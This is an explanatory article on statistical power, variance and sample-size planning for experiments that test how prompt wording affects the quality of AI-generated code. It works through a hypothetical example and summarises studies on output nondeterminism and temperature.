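# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in experiments on the quality of generated code

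## What is being compared, and how can chance mislead?

Researchers who study AI-written software often run prompt experiments. They give a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and code to produce more of it) the same programming problems under two or more versions of a prompt, and compare the programs it writes. The versions may differ in an instruction, tone, or a remark about what the code is for. The comparison is difficult because the quality of the programs also varies when the prompt stays the same.

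Quality here means more than working code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving generated code, separates correctness from maintainability, efficiency and security, because a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, slow or open to attack. The review cites BaxBench, a set of back-end programming tasks where attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

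Researchers vary the context of a request to learn whether training has given a model one standard of workmanship for every setting or taught it to follow cues. Only in the second case should the quality of its code depend on whether the prompt mentions a weekend hobby or a bank. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* that cue-following could arise because training text pairs certain ways of asking with certain kinds of answer, so a phrase can shift the output even if the model does not understand the social situation. They gave five models the same problems under nine framings, and some framings, especially those that stressed urgency, were associated with less correct and less secure code.

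Other experiments change only a few words of the prompt. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, added the sentence "This code will run in production." to 24 back-end tasks and deliberately crashed the resulting programs. Among four hosted models, the share of working programs that left data half-updated after a crash fell by 9 percentage points. Among six models run locally, it did not change. The security company CrowdStrike tested remarks irrelevant to the task in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such a remark, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

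A difference is easier to interpret when the remark is irrelevant. A programmer might reasonably write less error handling for a script that will run once, and a model that does the same is not obviously at fault. But before interpreting a difference, researchers need to know whether the prompt caused it.

### The example experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model writes worse code when the prompt describes the code as a throwaway script than when it describes the code as part of a production service. These two descriptions are the prompt conditions. She collects 40 tasks, each a single programming problem such as "read this log file and count the errors per hour". For each task under each condition, she asks the model for ten programs, called generations, each in a fresh session.

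She then computes 12 quality metrics for every program. A quality metric is any number that describes a program, such as its running time or complexity. Her main metric is the number of warnings a static analyser gives per 100 lines of code. A static analyser is a tool that reports likely faults and style problems without running the code.

| Feature of the example experiment | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 |
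| Prompt conditions | 2 (throwaway script, production service) |
| Generations per task and condition | 10 |
| Programs in total | 800 |
| Quality metrics | 12 |
| Main metric | Warnings per 100 lines |
| Standard deviation between generations of one task | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation between task means | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation of the condition's true effect from task to task | 0.3 |

A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. The 1.0 in the table means that if a task averages 4 warnings per 100 lines under one condition, individual programs for that task will often have about 3 or 5. The 2.0 is larger because some tasks produce many more warnings than others. The 0.3 measures how much the condition's effect varies between tasks. For example, the throwaway description might add 0.4 warnings on a file-parsing task and remove 0.1 on a sorting task. A real researcher would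 have to estimate all three numbers from data, but in this example they are known, to keep the arithmetic simple.

A condition is an idea, but the model receives only a wording, a specific text that expresses the idea. "This is a throwaway script" and "I'll delete this after running it once" are two wordings of one condition. When Deaconu and colleagues wrote their pressure framing, they saw two ways to read its definition and tested both. In one, the user will watch the model work, and in the other, the user will review the work afterwards. The example experiment has one wording per condition, so strictly speaking it compares two texts.

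### How far chance can move a result

Suppose the description has no effect, and someone tests it with one task and one program per condition. The two programs will still differ. If warnings per 100 lines are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each condition, the gap will exceed one warning per 100 lines in almost half of such trials. Anyone who looked at a single pair could easily conclude, wrongly, that the throwaway prompt had made a difference.

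Averaging many programs shrinks these accidents, and the standard error measures what is left of them. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, over imagined repeats of the whole experiment. For the example, take first the simplest kind of repeat, in which the researcher keeps her 40 tasks and asks the model for fresh programs. The calculation runs in variances, which are squared standard deviations:

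- One generation has a variance of 1.0² = 1.0, so the average of ten has a variance of 0.1.
- The difference between two such averages, one per condition, has a variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
- Averaging that difference over 40 tasks leaves 0.2 / 40 = 0.005, and the square root of 0.005 is about 0.071.

The standard error of the difference between conditions is therefore 0.071 warnings per 100 lines. Differences in how warning-prone the tasks are do not affect it, because every task appears under both conditions and these differences cancel in the subtraction.

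Now suppose the throwaway programs average 5.15 warnings per 100 lines and the production programs 5.00. The estimated effect size, which is the magnitude of the change in the metric's own units, is 0.15 warnings per 100 lines, or about one extra warning every 670 lines. A 95% confidence interval, computed as in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from about 0.01 to 0.29. If the researcher could repeat the experiment many times and compute an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. The 95% describes this procedure and is not the probability that the one interval she has contains the true difference.

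### Testing for a difference

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the effect is zero. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the choice of description does not change the average number of warnings on these tasks. CrowdStrike's stated null hypothesis is that, if no bias affects code security, remarks irrelevant to the task should not change how secure the code is.

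The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. The researcher's difference of 0.15 is 2.12 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.034. If the description had no effect, about 3.4% of repeats would show a gap of 0.15 or more in either direction. Counting both directions is sensible here because intuition about prompts is unreliable. When Kadam re-ran a set of published techniques, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability issues on every model tested.

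The most common mistake in reading a p-value of 0.034 is to take it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, or that chance alone produced the result. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so it cannot give the probability that the hypothesis is true. It also makes many other assumptions, including that nobody chose to present this analysis because its p-value was small. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, which covers 55 studies with thousands of participants, found misreadings of p-values widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

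By convention, researchers choose a significance level, usually 0.05, before they see the data, and call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at or below that level. The researcher's result, with a p-value of 0.034, is significant. This does not make the effect important, because a large enough experiment would make even a smaller difference significant. Judging whether one more warning in 670 lines matters requires knowledge of software.

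The significance level fixes how often the test raises a false alarm. If the description truly has no effect, a test at 0.05 will still declare one in about 5 of every 100 experiments, and each such result is a false positive. (The rate applies to one test on one metric; the researcher has 12 metrics, so at least one false alarm somewhere is a good deal more likely than 5%.)

The test can also miss an effect that exists. Power is the probability, calculated before the experiment, that the test will detect a true effect of a given size. The size must be stated because power depends on it. With her 40 tasks, the researcher has about an 81% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 warnings per 100 lines, but only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1. If the true difference is 0.1, she will most likely find nothing significant, and she would be wrong to report that the description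 has no effect.

Low power also causes baseless disputes. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power, the level researchers usually aim for. There is a 64% chance that both studies reach significance and a 32% chance that only one does. When only one does, readers see a contradiction between two studies that differ only by chance.

### Where the variation comes from

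The warnings in a single program depend on which task the model received and on which program it happened to produce. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, lets these contributions simply add:

**total variance = task variation + generation noise**

Task variation is the spread between the true averages of different tasks. Generation noise is the average spread between programs for the same task. In the example, the variance for a single program under one condition is 2.0² + 1.0² = 5.0, so four fifths of it comes from the tasks. Miller introduced this split to language model testing, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts across many tests, calling them data noise and prediction noise.

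An average score does not show how much results vary between attempts at the same question and how much they vary between questions. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US government's standards institute, describes a set of models that averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models answered each table question more consistently across attempts than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another.

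The balance between task variation and generation noise changes again when the quantity of interest is a difference between conditions. Subtracting the scores of two programs for the same task, one per condition, cancels the task's own level of warnings. The only task variation left comes from the condition's effect differing between tasks, which has a variance of 0.3² = 0.09. Generation noise contributes 2.0, because both programs add to it. Tasks therefore account for 80% of the variance of a single program's score but only about 4% of the variance of a difference. Wang found a similar pattern when comparing models on shared questions, where prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. Those data were scores for correct answers, and metrics such as warnings or running time may behave differently.

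### These 40 tasks, or tasks of this kind

The standard error of 0.071 assumes that every repeat of the experiment uses the same 40 tasks, so it applies only to the description's average effect on those tasks. Sometimes that is enough, as for a company that has the same 40 jobs rewritten every month. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is only to know the listed answers. In such cases, only generation noise counts as error, and enough generations can make it as small as needed.

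Most researchers want to say something broader, about tasks of this kind. Then the 40 tasks are themselves a sample, and another researcher with an equally good list would have obtained a somewhat different average effect. Miller formalises this by treating the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. In the example, the variation of the effect between tasks now joins the calculation:

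standard error = √((0.09 + 0.2) / 40) ≈ 0.085

The observed difference is still 0.15, but the 95% confidence interval now runs from about −0.02 to 0.32, and the p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.078. The same 800 programs give a significant effect when the question is about these 40 tasks, but not when it is about tasks of this kind in general, so the two results do not conflict. The power to detect a true average difference of 0.2 also drops, from 81% to 65%. Even an unlimited number of generations per task would leave a standard error of 0.3 / √40, or about 0.047, and only more tasks can reduce it further.

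NIST makes the same distinction for test scores, between "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" across the wider universe of similar ones, and notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Among the code experiments, Mahmud and colleagues chose to generalize to similar tasks, so they computed their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks from their set of 24. Although the four hosted models wrote 960 programs under each version of the prompt, the interval around the 9-point drop runs from 1 point to 19, partly because there were only 24 tasks.

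The broader claim also assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample of the kind in question, which no formula can establish. They rarely do, because researchers write tasks themselves or take them from existing collections. Mahmud and colleagues say that their tasks cover common back-end work and are not a sample of real code. The meaning of an interval of −0.02 to 0.32 for "tasks of this kind" therefore depends on how well the researcher describes the kind.

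## How much does generated code vary when the prompt stays the same?

The example experiment assumes a generation noise of 1.0 warnings per 100 lines. In a real experiment, the amount of noise depends on the model, task, metric and settings, and some often remains even when a researcher tries to eliminate it.

### How one prompt leads to different programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, the model uses the prompt and everything written so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text.

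A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token has a 60% chance of being "for", a 30% chance of being "while" and a 10% chance of being "if". At temperature 0.5, the formula squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

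The random draws come from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same series, so if the probabilities are also the same, the model writes the same program.

Generated code can vary a lot even when each token is very predictable. If a program is 300 tokens long and the top token has a probability of 99% at every step, the model will take the top token all 300 times in only about 5% of attempts. Many departures are harmless, such as a different variable name, but an early one changes the probabilities for everything after it, because each token depends on the text so far. A program that begins by loading a library for text patterns will probably search the log file for patterns, while one that begins by loading a library for tables will probably split each line into columns. The static analyser may find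 quite different faults in the two programs.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same program

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same prompt often gives different programs because the token scores can change slightly from one request to the next. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a far smaller error can decide which one ranks first.

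The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traces variation in a model's output for the same prompt to changing load on the server, in a passage of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The post rejects the common explanation that the main cause is the unpredictable order in which the many parts of a graphics chip finish their work. A server handles requests from many users together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and therefore the order of the additions, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. The program a researcher receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

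Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by rewriting the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs without this change and all matched with it, at an overhead of about 34%. SGLang, a program for running models on one's own computers, now has a deterministic mode based on the same work. Hardware can still affect the output, so exact repeatability may also require using the same machines.

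A very small difference in a model's output can decide whether the program works. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent, a model that works in many steps and runs commands as it goes. Both runs used temperature 0, and the task was to change how the web framework Django splits long lists into pages. The outputs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, studied more of the code and solved the task.

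Users of commercial models may not be able to set the temperature to 0. Anthropic's API began rejecting any temperature other than the default with Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, according to a user's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* For Claude Fable 5, released that June, the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, according to the AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5*. Fable 5.1 also returns an error for other values, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to many models.

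The failure can be harder to notice with Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter is a service that forwards requests to models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the ignored settings. A researcher who requests temperature 0 through OpenRouter could unknowingly report a setting that never took effect. Rules differ between companies and change between versions, so she should check how her exact model's documentation treats both temperature and seed.

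### Early measurements on ChatGPT

The first large measurements of random variation in generated code used old versions of ChatGPT, so their exact figures are out of date, but they still show which aspects of a program can vary. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) requested five programs for each of 829 problems from three collections. They ran every program on the problem's tests and compared the outputs, whether or not they were correct.

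At the default temperature of 1, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same output for 76% of problems in the CodeContests collection, 51% in APPS and 48% in HumanEval. This measure is strict, because one differing program is enough to break the agreement. Any two programs for the same problem agreed on an average of 27% of test outputs in CodeContests, 47% in APPS and 67% in HumanEval. Still, for 40% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

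At temperature 0, the share of problems on which the five programs never all agreed fell to 44%, 27% and 18%. When Ouyang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for five programs within a single request at temperature 0, the programs were identical, but programs from separate requests still differed. This pattern is consistent with differences caused by server conditions, though the experiment could not establish the cause. The team also reviewed 76 papers on code generation and found that only 21% had taken this kind of variation into account.

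Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, looked beyond correctness. They chose 18 problems from the practice site LeetCode and had ChatGPT solve each one ten times in each of five programming languages. At a temperature of 0.7, all three aspects of quality they measured varied between trials:

- **Correctness.** For one problem in JavaScript, five of the ten programs were accepted, one gave a wrong answer, one was too slow and three crashed.
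- **Complexity.** For one problem in Java, four programs had low cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through the code), five had moderate and one had high.
- **Security.** For one problem in C, three of seven programs failed to check whether the computer had actually given them the memory they requested. The team had set aside the other three programs because they only returned a fixed value.

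The noise also varied widely between tasks and metrics. On an easy problem about climbing stairs, all ten programs in each language were correct, but six of the ten C programs had low cyclomatic complexity and four had moderate. A researcher who checked only correctness would have missed the variation in complexity. The 1.0 in the example experiment is an average over tasks for one metric, and each of the other 11 metrics would need its own figure.

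At temperature 0, Liu and colleagues got identical programs in all ten trials for every combination of problem and language except one. Ouyang and colleagues saw far less stability, but the two teams used different versions of the model and different problems, and either could explain the contrast. Liu and colleagues' results did differ between trials, even at temperature 0, when ChatGPT received its own faulty program back and had up to five rounds to repair it.

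### Sixty thousand agent runs

Small differences between runs can grow more when an agent writes the code, because the result of each command it runs affects its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, each with automated tests that check whether a repair works. They ran three models with each of two scaffolds (the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results), both at temperature 0 and at the temperature recommended for the model. They ran each of these 12 set-ups ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

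| Model and scaffold | Tasks solved at recommended temperature (mean ± standard deviation) | Tasks solved at temperature 0 (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
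| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The standard deviations measure how much the overall score changed from one pass through the 500 tasks to the next. The best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. At temperature 0, three of the six standard deviations were above 1.5 points, and none was lower than at the recommended temperature. A standard deviation estimated from only ten passes can easily be off by a quarter, so the apparent increases may be due to chance. But nothing in the table suggests that temperature 0 made the scores steadier.

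The gap between the best and worst runs also depends on how many runs and tasks a study has. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran seven models 128 times each on the 164 HumanEval problems and found gaps of 11 to 27.5 points. The gaps are this wide partly because 128 runs give more chances for an extreme score than ten do, and 164 tasks average out less noise than 500. The standard deviation, which ranged from 2.5 to 4.9 points in that study, is better for comparisons because it does not grow with the number of runs in this way.

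The standard deviation of 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym is small because it describes an average over 500 tasks. It corresponds to a variance of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11, for a single task. A yes-or-no result that succeeds 34.4% of the time has a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.23. Generation noise therefore accounts for roughly half of the variance of a single result, and differences between tasks account for the rest. Consistent with this, the agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% in all five.

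Wang describes a more precise way to estimate generation noise, which is to compute the variance between attempts within each task and then average over tasks. In a simulation with 100 yes-or-no tasks and five runs, this estimate had a variance about 500 times smaller than an estimate based on the five overall scores. A researcher planning a prompt experiment can therefore learn a good deal about this noise from a small pilot if she keeps the results for each task.

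The agents' runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at temperature 1, and at token 56 even at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, because differences have more time to accumulate, but they left that question to future work.

They also calculated how many passes through the benchmark it takes to detect a real improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs

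n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

passes. The 1.96 comes from the significance level of 0.05, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2 points, the result is 8.8, so nine passes. Halving the difference quadruples the number.

| True improvement | Passes needed if σ = 0.7 | Passes needed if σ = 1.5 | Passes needed if σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
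| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The three values of σ are the lowest, median and highest in the study. At the median value, detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36 passes for each of two agents, or 36,000 task attempts in total. The smallest entries are optimistic because they are calculated as if σ were already known, and a researcher who runs only one pass per agent can't estimate σ from overall scores.

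The table also treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so nine passes are enough to establish a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, but not on similar software problems in general. Suppose the true improvement averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The choice of tasks then contributes a standard error of 20 / √500, or about 0.9 points, and the power cannot rise above about 61% however often the agents run. Miller's sample-size formula includes the variation between tasks as well as between runs.

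### What a lower temperature does to the noise

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce generation noise, even where an interface allows it, and supports this with an example that can be worked by hand. In the example, a model answers each of a set of true-or-false questions with a single token. At temperature 1, its probability p of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

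- The average score on a question is p, and the variance of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/12. This is the task variation.
- A single answer to a question has a variance of p(1 − p), which averages 1/6 over all the questions. This is the generation noise.
- Together they make a total variance of 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4.

At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on questions where p was above one half and always wrong on the others. This removes the generation noise, but half of the questions now have an average score of 1 and the other half 0. The task variation therefore triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total stays the same as before.

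Collecting more answers per question reduces the noise at temperature 1 but not at temperature 0. With ten answers per question at temperature 1, the generation noise shrinks to 1/60 and the total to 1/10. At temperature 0, the ten answers are identical, so the total stays at 1/4 and the researcher can reduce it only by adding more questions.

Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of how well models reason about what code does, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from randomness in generation at 0.8, but the total was similar.

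The same exchange would reduce the power of the example experiment. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model writes exactly one program for each task and description, and that this program lies about as far from the task's average as a single program typically does at temperature 1. The variance of the difference on one task is then 0.09 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.09, and the standard error over 40 tasks is √(2.09 / 40), or about 0.23, compared with 0.085 for ten varied generations. The power to detect a true difference of 0.2 across tasks of this kind would fall from 65% to about 14%. Repeating the experiment on the same tasks would not reveal the problem, because every repeat would return the same 80 programs.

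If the same prompt always produces the same program, and the researcher cares only about these 40 tasks, she gets an exact answer. But that answer applies only to the exact wording of the two descriptions. Adding a comma to one of them could produce different programs and a different result.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average that the researcher is trying to measure. If the probabilities in Miller's example ran from 1/3 to 1, the average score would be 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. In the HumanEval tests by Song and colleagues, greedy decoding raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 84.1% to 89.6% and the much smaller Llama-3-8B's from 31.8% to 58.5%. DeepSWE-preview's score instead fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. A researcher who wants to know how a prompt affects code in ordinary use should therefore test the model at the temperature people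 ordinarily use.

### Why a shared seed barely helps

Fixing the seed does not have this drawback, since it leaves the average unchanged. Engineers who compare two designs in a simulation often feed both the same random numbers, so that chance affects both alike and much of the noise cancels. The researcher might also hope to pair the two conditions this way, using one seed for the first throwaway program and the first production program, another for the second pair, and so on.

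The possible gain depends on the correlation ρ between the generation noise in the two programs. The variance that generation contributes to their difference is

1.0 + 1.0 − 2ρ

If the random variation were fully shared, ρ would be 1 and this noise would vanish. With language models, the sharing soon breaks down, even when both runs use the same random numbers. To draw a token, the software can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose range contains the random number. For example, "for" might cover the range from 0 to 0.60 under one description and from 0 to 0.58 under the other. A random number of 0.30 then gives "for" in both programs, but 0.59 gives "for" in the first and "while" in the second. From then on, the two texts are out of step. The fiftieth random number may pick a variable name in one program and a closing bracket in the other, so sharing that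 number no longer makes the programs vary together.

Most of each program will usually come after that point. In the agent experiments, even runs with identical prompts at temperature 0 soon diverged, and runs with different prompts are less likely to keep matching. If ρ were 0.05, the variance from generation would fall from 2.0 to 1.9, and the standard error of the example experiment would fall from 0.085 to 0.084. An eleventh generation per task and condition would reduce the standard error further, to 0.082.

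Seeds are more useful for reproducing a result later, on a system that is otherwise deterministic. Wang calls even this use brittle, because it works only with exactly the same model. Each of the ten generations for a task and condition also needs its own seed, because reusing one seed on such a system would produce the same program ten times.

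## How many tasks and how many generations does a small shift require?

With 40 tasks and ten generations per task and condition, the example experiment has a 65% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 warnings per 100 lines across tasks of this kind. For a true difference of 0.1, the chance is 22%. Before collecting data, the researcher can instead choose the difference she wants to detect and the power she wants, then solve for the number of tasks.

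### The sample-size formula

Miller gives a formula for paired comparisons, which follows from two facts about the standard error (SE) of the difference:

- To be significant at the 0.05 level, the estimated difference must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
- The estimate varies around the true difference, δ. In 80% of repeats it is above δ − 0.84 SE, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.

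The power is 80% when these two points coincide, so that δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, or δ = 2.80 SE. (This ignores the very small chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.) The standard error is the square root of the variance of the difference on one task, divided by the number of tasks. Substituting it and solving for the number of tasks gives

**n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²**

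| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example experiment |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of tasks | 40 |
| δ | True average difference the experiment should detect | The researcher's choice |
| z(α/2) | Standard errors from zero needed for significance at level α | 1.96 for α = 0.05 |
| z(β) | Further standard errors needed to keep the chance of missing the effect at β | 0.84 for β = 20%, or 80% power |
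| ω² | Variance of the true difference between conditions from task to task | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| σ₁², σ₂² | Variance between generations of one task, under each condition | 1.0 each |
| K₁, K₂ | Generations per task, under each condition | 10 each |

To detect a difference of 0.1 with ten generations, the researcher needs 2.80² × (0.09 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 0.1², or 228 tasks. That comes to 4,560 programs. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes a quarter as many tasks, 57. Raising the power from 80% to 90% would take about a third more tasks in either case.

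Often the number of tasks is already settled, because the researcher is using an existing collection. She can then solve the formula for δ, which gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that her design detects with the chosen power:

**δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × √((ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / n)**

| Generations per task and condition (40 tasks) | Programs in total | Minimum detectable effect (warnings per 100 lines) |
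|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 800 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.13 |

With 40 tasks, going from one generation to ten lowers the detectable difference by 0.40, while going from ten to fifty lowers it by only 0.08 and takes 3,200 more programs. Extra generations can never bring it below 0.13, because they don't reduce the variation of the effect between tasks.

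The minimum detectable effect is larger than the smallest difference that can come out significant. With ten generations, an observed difference of 0.17 is just large enough to be significant, at 1.96 standard errors from zero. But if the true difference were 0.17, about half of all repeats would produce a smaller estimate and miss significance.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems with a detailed and a minimal prompt, five times each. The design had 80% power only for prompt effects of about 5 percentage points or more, so they do not claim that the prompts were equally good.

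The formula treats the variances as known. With few tasks, uncertainty in the variances makes the detectable effect somewhat larger. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 independent series of revisions to a model's harness, or scaffold. The change in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points between series, so the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 6.4 points. Allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation raises this to 6.7. With 126 series, the study could have detected a change of about 3 points, at a cost of about $85,000.

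The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Testing all 12 metrics would require a stricter significance level and therefore more tasks.

### Why two prompts leave mostly generation noise

Pairing matters so much because it shrinks ω². If x₁ and x₂ are a task's true averages under the two conditions, then

ω² = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) − 2 Cov(x₁, x₂)

The covariance measures how strongly tasks that score high under one condition also tend to score high under the other. In the example, each variance is about 4.0, and ω² is only 0.09 because the two sets of averages have a correlation of about 0.99. A task that leads the model to write warning-prone file handling for a throwaway script also does so for a production service. If the researcher instead used 40 tasks for the throwaway condition and a different 40 for the production condition, she would still have 800 programs, but the covariance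 would be zero and the minimum detectable effect would rise from 0.24 to 1.27.

Pairing does not reduce generation noise, because that noise is uncorrelated between the two conditions. A comparison of two prompts on one model usually has a small ω² but keeps the full generation noise from both prompts, so repeating generations on each task reduces the larger part of the variance.

Repeated generations improve the precision of a single average score much less than that of a difference between conditions. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because most of the variance came from the choice of problems. On average, 80% of the problems had the same verdict in all five runs. In the example experiment, going from one generation per task to unlimited generations would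 narrow the interval around one condition's average by about 11% and the interval around the difference between conditions by 79%.

Wang measured the combined benefit on correctness tests. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, two models that each solve about half must differ by the following amounts for the gap to be significant:

| Design | Gap needed for significance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
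| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 |
| Paired and averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 |

These are thresholds for p < 0.05, so a true gap equal to the threshold would reach significance only about half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 16 points for the weakest design and 3 to 6 for the strongest. Pairing or averaging alone helps only a little because the other source of noise remains.

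The gain is larger when the two systems are more alike. Wang used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as generation did. The difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged the scores over five consecutive stages of training. Two prompts to the same model should be at least as similar as those two models, although Wang did not test prompts directly.

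Wang's measurements also give a rough planning rule for yes-or-no results with one generation per task in each condition. In most tests, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. A researcher who expects a model to solve half of her tasks can therefore replace the whole bracket in the sample-size formula with 0.25. She would need about 785 tasks to detect a 5-point change.

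Quality metrics may behave differently from Wang's correctness scores. A throwaway description might lead the model to drop error handling from every program that reads a file but change nothing in programs that sort a list. The effect on warnings would then differ widely between tasks. If the standard deviation of the effect across tasks were 1.0 instead of 0.3, the smallest difference the example experiment could detect would be 0.49, and unlimited generations would only reduce this to 0.44. The researcher needs a pilot on her own metric to estimate how much the effect varies between tasks.

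### Dividing a budget between tasks and generations

If the total number of programs is the only limit, the best plan is to generate one program per task and condition and use as many tasks as possible. Spreading the example's 800 programs over 400 tasks would lower the minimum detectable effect from 0.24 to 0.20. A program for a new task helps average out both task variation and generation noise, whereas another program for an existing task helps only with the noise.

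But someone has to write each task, or find it and check that its instructions make sense. Let a task cost c and a generation cost g. Then n tasks cost n × (c + 2Kg), and for a fixed total the variance of the estimate is proportional to

(ω² + 2σ²/K) × (c + 2Kg)

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on K. The term 2ω²gK grows with K and the term 2σ²c/K shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

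**K = (σ / ω) × √(c / g)**

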